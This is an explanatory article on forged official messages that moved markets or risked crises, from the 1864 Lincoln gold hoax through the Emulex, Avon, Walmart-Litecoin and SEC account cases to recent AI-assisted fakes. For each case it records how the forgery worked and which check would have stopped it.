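# Fabricated official communications as triggers for market and military crises

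## What a forged official message is and how it can cause a crisis

A forged official message falsely appears to come from a body whose statements people act on, such as a government, company, regulator, news agency or armed force. Forgers have used letters, imitation news dispatches, press releases, broadcasts and social media accounts. A forgery can cause a crisis because people may act on it before they learn it is false. Traders may sell, officials may give orders and commanders may raise an alert, and the effects of some of these actions continue after the message is corrected.

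### Four things that look alike

A startling official statement that turns out to be false can have one of four origins, and each calls for a different defence.

A forged message may come from a genuine channel, such as an official social media account, that an outsider has taken over. Intruders hijacked the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, in 2013 and hacked Qatar's state news agency in 2017. Checking the sender's name doesn't expose this kind of forgery, because the name is correct. The channel's owner has to prevent the takeover, for example with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

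A lookalike is a false account, website or address that resembles a genuine one. In November 2022 a Twitter user paid for a verification badge on an account named after the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. A stronger password on the company's own account could not have prevented this, but a reader who knew the company's real handle could have spotted the fake.

A forged document or image can also reach the public through people who believe it, as a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon did in May 2023. The forger then does not need a trusted account, because the journalists, brokers and strangers who share the forgery make it credible. The remedy is corroboration by an independent source, and ten accounts sharing the same picture do not count as independent.

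Finally, the owner of a genuine channel can make an honest mistake. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile warning to phones across the state because an employee mistook a drill for a real attack. The alert did come from the agency, so no check of its origin would have revealed that it was false.

### From forgery to correction

A forged message goes through five stages. First, it gains authority from a stolen account, a familiar format or a trusted person who repeats it. Second, people or machines read it. In modern markets, the first reader may be a news-reading algorithm, a program that turns headlines or posts into trading signals without human involvement. Third, the readers sell, publish the story or alert a superior. Fourth, the effects spread to others who never saw the message and respond only to a falling price or a neighbour's troops on alert. Finally,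 the supposed author or someone who checked issues a correction.

The steps can overlap. Readers who act on a forgery often give it more authority. For example, when a respectable newspaper prints a forgery, it becomes more believable than it was on a loose sheet of paper. A correction may also reach some readers hours before others.

### Why official words carry such weight

Governments rarely make major announcements, such as a troop call-up or a bank rescue, so readers have little idea what a normal one looks like and good reason to think each one matters. Nearly all messages that look official are genuine, so believing them is a sensible habit.

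Doubting a real message can also do harm. A trader who waits ten minutes to confirm true bad news sells after everyone else has sold, and an officer who dismisses a true warning may lose far more. Forgers rely on people reasonably acting on official messages because such messages are usually real.

Some official statements, such as a regulator's approval or a declaration of war, create the event they announce. A reporter can't go and look at the event to check it, the way they could a fire, a battle or most other news. Anyone who wants to check has to reach the issuer, or someone who can speak for the issuer, possibly in the middle of the night.

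### The forged proclamation of May 1864

All of these elements were present in New York on 18 May 1864, in the fourth year of the American Civil War. Since 1862 the government had issued a paper currency, the greenback, that holders could not exchange for gold on demand. Willard, Guinnane and Rosen (1996) explain in *Turning Points in the Civil War* that the greenback's price depended on the course of the war because people hoped to convert greenbacks into gold dollars one for one afterward, and a longer, costlier war made that less likely. Bad news for the Union therefore lowered the value of the greenback, which meant that the price of gold in greenbacks rose.

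Joseph Howard Jr., city editor of the *Brooklyn Eagle*, had lost heavily in stocks and gold. According to a 2014 article by Peter Cozzens, now on HistoryNet, Howard tested his idea by showing a broker what he called an advance copy of a presidential proclamation. The broker agreed that it would drive gold up, and Howard bought gold. On the night of 17 May he dictated the text to a young reporter, Francis Mallison, who wrote out copies in the style of the AP, which supplied the city's papers with telegraphed news.

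Mallison sent a boy round the newspaper offices between three and four in the morning. The AP had by then given its "all-in" signal that the night's news was complete, according to a book excerpt on CrimeReads. The editors had gone home, leaving the presses to foremen and night managers. Major General John A. Dix, the army's commander in New York, examined the sheets later that day and found that they were thin copying paper "like the dispatches of the Associated Press". He told Washington in a telegram, printed in *Union Letters, Orders, Reports*, that the forgery was "admirably calculated to deceive" in handwriting and everything else.

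Howard's forgery had Lincoln cite "the situation in Virginia, the disaster at Red River, the delay at Charleston", set 26 May as a day of fasting and prayer, and call for 400,000 men aged 18 to 45. Any state that had not met its quota by 15 June would face a draft. New Yorkers had rioted over the draft less than a year before. The forgery was also close to the truth. The Lincoln Memorial Shrine's *The Gold Hoax* quotes a note Lincoln wrote that same day, in which he mentioned signing "a very modest paper" the night before about drafting 300,000.

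Each newspaper's response depended largely on who was still at work. At the *Times*, the night editor was still there. He did not recognise the handwriting, so he sent a note to the nearby AP office asking where the dispatch came from. The AP replied at once that it was "false as hell". The *Daily News* held off printing it after consulting the *Times*, according to The Civil War Monitor's *Fake News, 1864*. The *Herald* printed the proclamation, but its staff discovered the fraud before any copies left the building.

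The *World* and the *Journal of Commerce* published the forged message. The night foreman at the *Journal of Commerce* had four men, and his office was too far from the other papers to send anyone to ask what they were doing. The paper's own history, *Why Lincoln closed the JoC*, describes his choice as between being scooped and possibly being hoaxed. He tore the sheets into strips so his men could set the type faster, and nobody read the whole text before it went to press.

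By morning a crowd had gathered at the *Journal of Commerce* to ask whether the proclamation was genuine. The financial editor told them it must be, because it had come over the AP's wires. In fact, it had not been sent by wire at all. The AP had told the *Times* before dawn, when the paper asked, that the proclamation was forged, but according to HistoryNet's chronology it did not issue a public denial until 11 a.m.

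Popular accounts exaggerate the rise in the gold price, or at least how long it lasted. Civil War Months' *The Gold Hoax* (2024) puts the jump at 10 percent, and Cozzens says prices soared at the opening bell. The price did climb quickly before the exchanges opened. But the editors of the *World* posted a notice of the forgery on their bulletin board, the alarm subsided, and gold traded on the stock exchange only very slightly above the previous day's price. Willard and colleagues list the five largest one-day changes in the greenback during the war, the smallest of them 5.5 percent, and 18 May 1864 is not among them. An ordinary false report that Petersburg had fallen moved the greenback by about 5 percent that September. It is doubtful that Howard made any money. The Civil War Monitor says he profited, while Cozzens says this is unknown.

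The government issued its denial quickly once someone asked for it. At 11.35 a.m., Secretary of State William Seward received a query from Dix, who asked for an immediate answer because a steamer was about to carry the news to Europe. Seward declared the paper "an absolute forgery" and sent his statement to the New York press and to the American ministers in London and Paris.

The rest of the response was far less careful. Lincoln ordered Dix to arrest the editors, proprietors and publishers of both newspapers and to occupy their printing offices by force. A further order at 2 p.m., preserved in *Union Letters, Orders, Reports*, was to seize the New York offices of the Independent Telegraph Company, including the one in the Gold Room, where traders dealt in gold. Secretary of War Edwin Stanton and Seward believed the company had knowingly transmitted the forgery from Washington. Dix, who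 thought the newspapers were victims, asked whether the arrests could wait for his investigation, and Stanton told him to obey at once. Soldiers closed the newspapers and the telegraph offices that day. The *Journal of Commerce* says its editor, William Prime, was arrested; according to Cozzens, Lincoln withdrew the part of the order requiring arrests.

Two days later a tip from the broker led to Howard, who confessed. He called the hoax "a stock-jobbing operation", meaning a scheme to move prices for gain, according to Dix's report, reproduced in Civil War Notebook's *Major-General John A. Dix to Edwin M. Stanton, May 20, 1864* (2016). Lincoln let the newspapers reopen, but papers of both parties had already condemned him for closing them. Cozzens also says the hoax delayed the real call for troops until 18 July. That may overstate its effect, since Lincoln's note of 18 May already placed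 the draft "in July as I remember".

So the market recovered within the day, and much of the lasting harm came from officials who guessed wrongly about who had deceived them.

### The market terms

Howard bought gold and waited for its price to rise. Forgers today can place more kinds of bets, and the shock can spread through markets in more ways.

A stock index is a number that tracks the combined value of a chosen group of shares. The S&P 500, for instance, follows about 500 large American companies. In headlines about a false report "wiping out" billions of dollars, the figure is usually the percentage fall in an index multiplied by the value of all the shares in it, most of which were not traded during the fall.

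A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a set later date. Gold dealers in New York made such agreements in the 1860s. Futures on a stock index settle in cash. If a contract is worth $50 per index point and the index falls from 5,000 to 4,950, the buyer loses $2,500 and the seller gains it. Each puts down a deposit that is only a fraction of the contract's $250,000 value, so a one percent move can cost a trader a large part of that deposit.

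A short sale is a bet that a share's price will fall. For example, a seller borrows 100 shares, sells them at $50 each, and must later buy 100 shares to return. If the price has dropped to $40, replacing them costs $4,000, and the seller keeps $1,000 of the original $5,000, before fees. If the price has risen, the seller loses money, and the potential loss is unlimited.

A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. It is meant to protect the investor, but a forged message can trigger it and cause a loss. For example, an investor might hold a share trading at $50 with a stop at $48. If a false report pushes the price below $48, the order takes effect and the broker sells at the best price available, say $47. If a denial brings the share back to $50 ten minutes later, the investor is still $3 a share worse off, and may never have seen the message.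 Each such sale can also push the price down towards the next investor's stop.

### Who forges, and why

Profit is the most obvious motive. Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press-release distributor Internet Wire, forged a release about the equipment maker Emulex in August 2000 when he faced losses on a short sale of its shares. A forger seeking profit needs people to believe the message for only minutes, but he has to place his trade beforehand, and the trade leaves evidence, as Howard's talk with his broker did.

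Protesters, by contrast, benefit from exposure because it brings attention to their cause. In January 2013, Jonathan Moylan, an Australian opponent of coal mining, issued a false statement in a bank's name announcing the withdrawal of a loan to the miner Whitehaven Coal. A state may forge a rival's words to isolate it or to justify a measure already in preparation. A prompt denial need not stop the plan from working, since governments that find the forgery useful can keep treating it as true. Some forgers only want to play a joke or prove that they could do it. They may have no position in the market and no idea how far the effects will spread.

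Readers can seldom tell these motives apart while the forgery is still affecting events. In his 1864 order, Lincoln treated the proclamation as treason, while Manton Marble, the editor of the *World*, accused the president and the Republicans of planting it. Both were wrong, because the forger was a newspaperman trying to recover his losses. When a forgery seems to come from a foreign government or a military command, the same mistake can lead to escalation (a step by one side in a dispute that raises the level of threat or force) against a country that had no part in it.

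## How forgeries come to look official

Most readers judge an official message by where it appears, not by its wording. If official messages usually appear there, readers assume that somebody has checked the sender, but the channel's operator has often checked much less than they suppose. Forgers have exploited this assumption on social media, on press-release wires and in a regulator's own filing system. In most of the best-documented cases, a single phone call or login setting would have stopped them.

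### The SEC's hijacked account

In January 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets, was about to decide whether exchanges could list funds that hold bitcoin. Most traders expected it to approve them. At 4.11 p.m. on 9 January, a post on the agency's account on X, formerly Twitter, announced the approval. The SEC did not approve the funds until the next day, but the forgery was believable because, like the proclamation of 1864, it was nearly true.

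According to a timeline the SEC (2024) later published, staff warned the public at 4.26 from the account of the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. They also deleted the post and, at 4.42, put a correction on the hijacked account. The first denial therefore came 15 minutes after the false post, and anyone who followed only the main account waited 31 minutes. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC disowned it, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*. These moves were about 2 and 4 percent of Bitcoin's price at the time, roughly $47,000.

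The intruders used a SIM swap, in which a fraudster gets a phone company to move a customer's number to another phone. Control of the number was enough to let them reset the password for the SEC's X account. X's support staff had disabled multi-factor authentication in July 2023 at the request of SEC employees who were having trouble logging in, and it stayed off until after the hijacking. The SEC found no sign that anyone had entered its own systems.

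Turning multifactor authentication back on might not have protected the SEC's account. Many people receive their second proof of identity as a code in a text message, and anyone who has taken over the phone number receives the code too. CyberScoop's *SEC blames sim-swapping, lack of MFA for X account hijacking* (2024) cites X's own figures for late 2021, when only 2.6 percent of accounts used a second proof and about three quarters of those relied on text messages.

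In a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2024), Senators Wyden and Cynthia Lummis pointed out that since 2021 X users had been able to remove their phone numbers and restrict logins to a security key, a small physical device the user must have with them. With those settings, the stolen number would have been useless. A 2022 federal policy required agencies to use logins of this strength, but only on systems they hosted themselves, so it did not cover the X account.

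In a statement quoted by The Record, X said that the hijacking of the SEC's account was "not due to any breach of X's systems" and noted that the account had no second login check. The SEC, in turn, pointed to the phone carrier. Wyden's staff blamed the SEC and asked why it had not moved to an app or a security key after X changed its login policy in March 2023, according to Dark Reading's *SEC X Account Hack Draws Senate Outrage*. Cryptocurrency thieves even hijacked the account of Mandiant, Google's own security firm.

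The SEC publishes its decisions on its website first and uses social media only to repeat them, so traders could also have checked the site and found no approval. But those who had waited months for this decision had only seconds to buy ahead of others, and a document missing from the website is weak evidence against an announcement on the agency's own account.

In May 2025 a judge sentenced Eric Council Jr., a 26-year-old from Alabama, to 14 months in prison for his part in the SIM swap. He also had to forfeit $50,000, about what he admitted receiving for such work. Council was hired for the swap, and someone else used the account to publish the post. When it announced the sentence, the Justice Department did not name his co-conspirators or say how much anyone made by trading bitcoin.

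The agency's security has improved since, but outside evaluators still could not rate its information security programme "effective" for the 2025 fiscal year, according to a February report by the SEC Office of Inspector General (2026). Their review covers far more than social media accounts, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the same thing could happen again.

### Emulex and the night shift

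A press-release wire is a service that companies pay to send their announcements to newsrooms, websites and trading desks all at once. Readers treat a release on a wire as the company's own words, so the wire's staff have to check that the company sent it.

Mark Jakob knew how Internet Wire handled press releases because he had worked there. In mid-August 2000 he sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a Californian maker of data-storage equipment, at about $80 each. A week later the shares had risen above $113 and he was down more than $97,000, according to the complaint described by the SEC (2000). On the evening of 24 August he emailed Internet Wire a fake release in Emulex's name, which said that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts and that a reported profit would be revised to a loss.

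The email reached a small overnight staff, a weakness Howard had also exploited in 1864. Internet Wire's chief executive told reporters that the email's attachments persuaded the staff that the day shift had already authorised the release (Los Angeles Times, *Fake Emulex Release Was Sent Via E-Mail*). A prosecutor said the message also claimed that the sales department had reviewed the matter (Richtmyer, 2000, *FBI nabs Emulex suspect*). So the staff did look for evidence of approval, but everything they looked at came from the forger.

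Internet Wire distributed the fake Emulex press release without calling the company. A University of Notre Dame case study published by the Page Society (2002) concludes that a call would have prevented the hoax. Lorry Lokey, president of the rival service Business Wire, said the same at the time. He told Sutel (2000), in *Internet Wire Increasing Security Following Hoax*, that the text was garbled, that its headline did not match the body, and that his own staff "would have called the company and said, is this for real?" Lokey had a commercial interest in saying so, but the faults he listed were visible in the release.

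Internet Wire published the release at 9.30 a.m. in New York, as the market opened. It was 6.30 a.m. at Emulex's headquarters, and the executives who could have denied the story were not yet at work. Over the next 43 minutes the shares slipped from the previous day's close of $113.06 to $103.94, a fall of 8 percent that drew little notice in such a volatile stock.

At 10.13, Bloomberg News sent the story to trading desks around the world. In the next 16 minutes, traders exchanged 2.3 million Emulex shares and the price fell to $43, as the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records. Nasdaq halted trading in Emulex at 10.29, after the company reported that the release was false. When trading resumed, the shares recovered to close at $105.75, down 6.5 percent on the day.

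So most of the fall came after a second, more respected organisation had repeated the forgery. Bloomberg had accepted the release at face value, but its readers assumed that such a well-known news service had confirmed it. Its editor in chief later conceded that Bloomberg had come up "somewhat short". Some of the selling in those 16 minutes must have been a reaction to the falling price rather than the headline, so the timing cannot show exactly how much of the fall was due to Bloomberg's reputation.

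Jakob profited from both the fall and the rebound. He made about $54,000 when he bought back the shares he had sold short. That is $18 a share, which means he paid around $62, not the $45 that the Page Society gives. Minutes later he bought 3,500 more shares, which he sold three days afterwards for a profit of over $186,000, more than three quarters of his total gain of $241,000. He was one of very few people in the market who knew for certain that the bad news was false and that the price would recover.

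The FBI traced the email to a computer at his college and arrested him six days after the hoax. A judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. In the civil case, he gave up about $353,000, which covered his gains, the losses he had avoided, and interest, and he paid a penalty of $102,642. He had also agreed in his plea to pay more than $100 million in restitution (SEC, 2001), which he was unlikely to be able to do as a 24-year-old student.

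An investor sued Internet Wire and Bloomberg for spreading the forgery without verifying it. A federal judge dismissed the case twice because the investor had not shown that either company meant to defraud anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Again Dismisses Suit Over Emulex Hoax*.

### Walmart, Litecoin and the return of the same mistake

At 9.30 a.m. on 13 September 2021, GlobeNewswire published a fake press release in Walmart's name about plans to start accepting Litecoin, one of the smaller cryptocurrencies, soon. Walmart knew nothing about it. The plan was plausible because the retailer had recently advertised for someone to lead its digital currency strategy (Case and Hajric, 2021).

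The forger behind the fake 2021 release announcing a Walmart partnership with Litecoin opened a GlobeNewswire account as "Walmart, Inc.", using a lookalike web domain that added "corp" to Walmart's name. The account had never issued a release before, and an email to the supposed press contact bounced, according to CoinDesk's *How Media Fell for a Lucrative Lie About Walmart* (2021). The Block's *Walmart has not partnered with Litecoin, despite reports* found that the domain had been registered only in late August. The release was absent from Walmart's press site and lacked the legal disclaimer that large public companies often attach.

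Litecoin rose from $175 to $233.44 in about 15 minutes. Reuters, CNBC and CoinDesk reported the deal (CoinDesk later admitted that its checks had failed). A verified Twitter account belonging to the Litecoin Foundation then reposted the news. Readers could reasonably take the repost as corroboration, because the foundation was supposedly the other party to the deal and the release quoted its leaders. But the employee on duty had seen the release, got excited and shared it while his boss was asleep. The foundation deleted the post about ten minutes later.

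Within another 45 minutes the price was back below $180. Walmart's own shares barely moved. Walmart (2021) said it had "no relationship with Litecoin", and GlobeNewswire took the release down around 11.15, long after the price had collapsed.

Nobody has publicly established who did it or how much they made. Regulators usually find such people by looking for well-timed trades, which is how they found Jakob, but the SEC has little access to data on who trades cryptocurrency. A forger who has learned from the Emulex case therefore has good reason to name a large company but trade something other than its stock.

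GlobeNewswire blamed a "fraudulent user account" and said "This has never happened before", according to Fox Business' *GlobeNewswire blames Walmart-Litecoin fakery on 'fraudulent user account'* (2021). The company announced new authentication steps. Less than two months later, on 5 November, another wire published a false release in which the grocer Kroger promised to accept a different currency, Bitcoin Cash. Bloomberg Law's *Kroger, Cision Probe Crypto Hoax After Fake News on Bitcoin Cash* (2021) reports that the currency briefly rose about 5 percent and that Bloomberg News had published this false announcement too.

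Checking Kroger's own website, the most obvious precaution, would not have exposed the forgery, because the fake release appeared there too. Kroger explained in Fox Business' *Kroger, like Walmart, hit by fake crypto press release* that its investor page published releases automatically from a PR Newswire feed, so the website was not an independent source. After the Emulex hoax, PR Newswire's chief executive had told Sutel that the company was meeting media outlets to reassure them about how it authenticated releases.

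Two decades of warning had made so little difference partly because Internet Wire fixed only the specific weakness Jakob had used. It stopped night staff from approving releases, which would not have stopped a false customer who signed up in advance. Volume mattered too, since GlobeNewswire's owner distributed some 200,000 releases a year, about 550 a day, and customers paid for speed. Meanwhile, organisations that republished the releases had removed people from the process. The AP redistributed some of GlobeNewswire's releases automatically, according to CoinDesk, and Kroger's website did the same with PR Newswire's.

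Incentives probably played a part as well. The investors who bought at the top bore the losses, while the wires suffered a few days of embarrassment and, after the Emulex rulings, had little reason to fear a lawsuit. Yet a wire could have checked the first release from a new account with little effort, by telephoning the company before publication on a number it had found for itself. This would not have delayed releases from established customers.

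### The false bid for Avon

Companies and investors file official documents with the SEC through EDGAR, an online system that publishes them immediately. At 11.34 a.m. on 14 May 2015, a filing in the name of PTG Capital Partners, a firm that did not exist, offered to buy the cosmetics company Avon at $18.75 a share, nearly three times the previous day's price. The name resembled that of TPG, a real private equity firm, and Fortune's *SEC enables Avon stock scam and doesn't seem to care* (2015) pointed out that "TPG Capital" appeared in two places in the text.

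Readers trusted the fake Avon filing because it was on a government website. But Private Funds CFO's *Avon hoax exposes SEC filing risk* reported that the SEC "does not verify if a filer is a real entity". A new filer had to supply an address and a notarised identity document. EDGAR then posted whatever the filer submitted, along with roughly 4,000 other documents a day. Avon's own filings had stronger protection, but an outsider bidding for Avon filed under their own name, and the document still appeared among Avon's records.

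In the indictment summarised in the Justice Department's *Bulgarian Man Arrested And Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*, prosecutors allege that the notary's stamp was also forged, using the details of a real Californian notary who had never seen the form. A call to that notary would have exposed the fraud before PTG could file anything, as would a call to the law firm named in the offer, whose phone numbers and addresses were fake.

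Avon's shares climbed from $6.60 to $8.00 in about half an hour, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them three times. More shares changed hands in that half hour than on a normal day. Bloomberg then reported that Avon had called the offer fake. Avon issued its own press release later, about an hour and a half after the filing.

Even at its peak, the price had risen only about an eighth of the way to $18.75. Traders would have paid nearly that much if they had been sure of the bid, so as a group they seem to have thought it was probably false. But the company had more than 400 million shares, so even a small chance of such a bid was worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

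The alleged forger, a Bulgarian trader named Nedko Nedev, made only about $5,000 in extra profit from this, according to the SEC (2015). Within three weeks, the SEC froze two accounts holding about $2 million. In 2020, a court ordered Nedev, who had not answered the civil case, to pay a $470,000 penalty, and two trading companies agreed to pay about $31,270 in profits and interest plus $1 million in penalties (SEC, 2020). The 2016 criminal charges remain allegations because no court has reached a verdict on them.

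The SEC had received a warning in December 2012, when a similar invented firm, PST Capital Group, used EDGAR to bid for the Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory in language nearly identical to the Avon filing's. Prosecutors attribute that bid to Nedev too. The filing arrived after the market had closed, so the company had the night to investigate and could announce before the opening that the offer seemed to be fake. The shares rose only 4.6 percent during the next day's trading, and Nedev's accounts sold none. The Avon filing came in the middle of a trading day, so investors lost money while the same kind of investigation took place.

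After the Avon affair, the SEC said that "filers are responsible for the truthfulness of their filings". The threat of punishment may deter established companies, but a fictitious firm has nothing to lose. Grassley (2015), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the agency how it verified filings and how many false ones it had found in three years. The Hill's *Grassley airs concerns about fake SEC filings* quotes him calling the problem a "systemic vulnerability". According to the legal publisher PLI, the SEC later accused a Virginia engineer of filing another false document, in the name of ABM Capital, after studying the agency's earlier cases. The agency has since tightened access to its filing system.

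### Lookalikes and the paid tick

A forger who cannot get into a trusted channel can imitate one. In April 1999 an employee or former employee of PairGain Technologies, a telecommunications equipment maker, posted a web page that closely resembled a Bloomberg news report and described a takeover of the company at twice its market value. The shares rose by more than 30 percent, then lost the gain a few hours later when word spread that the story was false. Gary Dale Hoke pleaded guilty to securities fraud. He received five years' probation and had to pay investors $93,000, Richtmyer reported.

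Forgers achieve less when they imitate only the format of an official release. In March 2000 somebody posted a false release on a Yahoo message board saying that the equipment maker Lucent had missed its earnings target. More than 20 further posts repeated the claim, and the shares fell from $62.62 to $60.37, less than 4 percent. The comparison with Emulex is imperfect because that release contained far worse news, but traders also had much less reason to believe a message board.

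In January 2013, the anti-coal campaigner Jonathan Moylan emailed journalists a forged press release with the logo of the Australian bank ANZ. According to the release, ANZ had withdrawn a A$1.2 billion loan for Whitehaven Coal's new mine at Maules Creek on environmental and ethical grounds. News organisations published the story, and Whitehaven's shares fell by about 9 percent, from A$3.52 to A$3.21, cutting the company's market value by some A$314 million. The shares recovered the same day after ANZ denied the story.

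The press contact number on the release was Moylan's own. At least one reporter called to check, which Internet Wire had failed to do, and Moylan answered as an ANZ executive. A call corroborates a message only if the caller gets the number from somewhere else. Calling ANZ's switchboard would have exposed the forgery.

Moylan made no money and had no position in the shares, but that did not help investors who had sold during the fall. Australia's securities regulator prosecuted him under a law that punishes false statements likely to move a price, whether or not the speaker profits. He pleaded guilty, and in July 2014 a judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison but released him at once on a promise of good behaviour.

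Twitter made impersonation easier in November 2022. Until then, the company had given a blue tick to well-known people and organisations after confirming their identity. Its new owner, Elon Musk, began selling the tick for about $8 a month without confirming who the buyers were. The tick looked the same, and many readers still took it as proof of identity.

On 10 November an account with a tick and the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly posted, "We are excited to announce insulin is free now." Its handle was @EliLillyandCo, which arguably looked more official than the company's real one, @LillyPad. The post stayed up for hours. Lilly apologised from its genuine account that afternoon, and Twitter suspended sales of the tick the next day. An identity check on the buyer, which Twitter had just abandoned, would have prevented the episode.

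Lilly's shares fell by more than 4 percent, or roughly $15 billion, on Friday 11 November. In popular accounts the forged post caused this fall, but it had appeared during trading hours on Thursday, and Lilly had disowned it the same day. In the other cases, the price moved within minutes of the message reaching a wide audience and reversed when the denial came. A fall that begins after the denial is hard to attribute to people who believed the post. Health-care shares in general also fell that Friday, while the wider market rose.

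The post may still have had some effect. It set off a public argument about the price of insulin, and investors might have sold because they expected politicians to act. They would then have been reacting to real anger rather than to a false announcement. Other drug makers also fell that day, so nobody can say how much of the decline the post caused, and the $15 billion figure is not a reliable measure of what a forgery can do.

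Even a tick that a platform grants carefully only identifies the account's owner, so it is no help after a hijacking like the SEC's or the AP's. It also does not show that the owner has checked what they share, as the Litecoin Foundation's repost demonstrated.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Channel | Check that would have stopped it | Price move | Time to first denial or halt | Forger's known gain | Legal outcome |
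|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | Press-release wire | Call to the company | Down 62% from previous close; ended the day 6.5% down | 59 minutes | About $241,000 | 44 months in prison; about $353,000 repaid and a $102,642 penalty |
| Whitehaven Coal, 2013 | Lookalike bank release | Call to the bank's own switchboard | Down about 9%; recovered the same day | Same day | None | 20-month sentence, released at once |
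| Avon, 2015 | Regulator's filing system | Call to the notary | Up about 21% | About 30 minutes | About $5,000 | $470,000 civil penalty by default; two companies paid just over $1 million; criminal charges unproven |
| Walmart and Litecoin, 2021 | Press-release wire | Call to the company before a new account's first release | Litecoin up 33%; nearly all lost within an hour | Under an hour | Unknown | No known charges |
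| Kroger and Bitcoin Cash, 2021 | Press-release wire, copied to the company's website | Call to the company | Bitcoin Cash briefly up about 5% | Same day | Unknown | No known charges |
| Eli Lilly, 2022 | Lookalike account with a paid tick | Identity check on the buyer of the tick | Down over 4% the next day; cause disputed | A few hours | None known | No known charges |
| SEC, 2024 | Hijacked account | Security key, with the phone number removed | Bitcoin up over $1,000, then down over $2,000 | 15 minutes | About $50,000 in fees to one participant; trading gains unknown | 14 months in prison; $50,000 forfeited |

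## What generative AI changes for the forger

Joseph Howard dictated his proclamation to a junior reporter, and the people who hijacked the SEC's account needed only one short post. Generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request, could reduce the money and skill such forgers need. It could also supply the paperwork and invented people that make a story credible, produce dozens of versions of a message, imitate a known voice or face, and tailor a message to one reader. The evidence for these changes is strongest for imitated voices in private calls and weakest for forgeries that move a whole market.

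### The false bid for Touchstone Exploration

Touchstone Exploration is a Calgary-based oil and gas company that produces in Trinidad and trades on the London and Toronto stock markets. Between May and November 2024, Christopher Woolcott, a man in his early forties from south-east London, bought almost £70,000 of its shares in his own name and those of his wife and son. He owed money, had difficulties with the tax authorities and, according to his barrister, wanted to recover what he had lost on Touchstone. Howard had also turned to forgery to recover losses, as had Mark Jakob.

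Woolcott wrote to the company as "Simon Jones" of Griffon Partners, a private equity firm that did not exist. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that he used an AOL address and claimed malware had disabled his business account. He offered £154 million in cash, about twice Touchstone's market value. He sent a forged letter from HSBC stating that the buyer had £217 million in an account and a £100 million credit facility, and another from "Marcus Allen", an invented solicitor at a real law firm.

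ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, played a small part in the forgery. Woolcott told investigators that he had used it for "document templates and guidance". He downloaded the logos from Google, improvised the signatures, printed the papers and posted them from a stationer's shop near his home.

Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought the offer "too good to be true" because it was all cash at almost double the share price. Colliander (2026) reports in *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* that the company had already noticed several warning signs when Baay agreed to meet the buyer's representative at a London hotel. Woolcott turned up as "Greg Thomas", put on a Boston accent and said his client was skiing in Switzerland. He pressed for the board to announce the bid. He had also joined an online chat group for Touchstone investors, where he planned to leak the news.

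Touchstone never announced the bid, so the forgery could not move the price. The false bidder for Avon could publish his offer himself, but Woolcott sent his to Touchstone and needed its directors to publish it. They had time to examine the offer and lost nothing by waiting.

Better documents would probably not have saved the scheme. Baay was suspicious of the price, and a flawless bank letter would not have explained why an unknown firm wanted to pay double. A call to HSBC or the law firm would have exposed even a perfect forgery.

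The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, opened a criminal investigation in March 2025. Its investigators linked three phone numbers, used under different invented identities, to a single handset. A parking payment then placed Woolcott's car near the shop, and Baay picked him out at an identity parade. On 10 September 2026 Woolcott pleaded guilty to one count of fraud by false representation and three of making a false instrument, according to the FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*.

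On 10 November a judge gave him a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). He must also do 200 hours of unpaid work and pay just over £4,600 in costs. American courts have been harsher. Jonathan Larmore, a property investor who made a false bid for the office company WeWork in 2023, got five years, although Colliander notes that he made no money from it either.

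It is hard to say how much easier ChatGPT made forgery, since the Avon forger's inventions were just as elaborate nine years earlier without it. A chatbot presumably saved Woolcott some hours and taught him what a takeover letter should contain, but it didn't help him with the phone, the post office receipt or the car park. Courts also see only the forgers who get caught, and a more careful forger might have got much more out of the same tool.

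### Seventeen articles about soda ash

Regulators in China have begun to punish people who use AI to write market rumours. These writers did not pretend to be a company or a government office, so their articles were not forged official messages, but the articles show the effect that easily produced text can have without a trusted name attached.

On 3 August 2026 the securities regulator in Sichuan province announced a penalty against Sun Zheyuan, an investor born in 1997. In November 2023 he had used an AI tool to turn online gossip about a company in Inner Mongolia that made soda ash, an ingredient of glass, into articles on his Baidu account. Four articles claimed that a broken boiler had stopped production for at least half a year. Two days later he posted 13 more, which claimed that an earthquake had damaged the factory. He traded soda-ash futures over the same period and made 85,000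 yuan after fees, roughly $12,000. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined him 400,000 yuan, according to the financial news site 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026).

Writing 17 articles was easy for Sun, but finding readers was harder. The articles had drawn fewer than 9,000 views in total, counted up to the day after each batch, and one article accounted for most of the views of the first four. Some investors took the story seriously enough to ask the company about it, while others reported Sun.

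Sun argued that he had not affected the market. The regulator rejected this, but did not have to prove that he had moved the price. Under its usual method, any profit from trading while the false information circulates counts as illegal gain. The 85,000 yuan is therefore his trading profit from that period, whether or not the rumours caused it.

Two other writers earned less than $30 each from false articles about a listed company. In August 2025 Feng Pengpeng published an article on WeChat about a made-up surge in orders for the company's chips, and Ban Keke published a more exaggerated version, which Ban later said an AI tool had generated. Feng made 119.83 yuan and Ban made 173.70 yuan. In May 2026 the Beijing regulator confiscated these sums and fined Feng 200,000 yuan and Ban 250,000 yuan.

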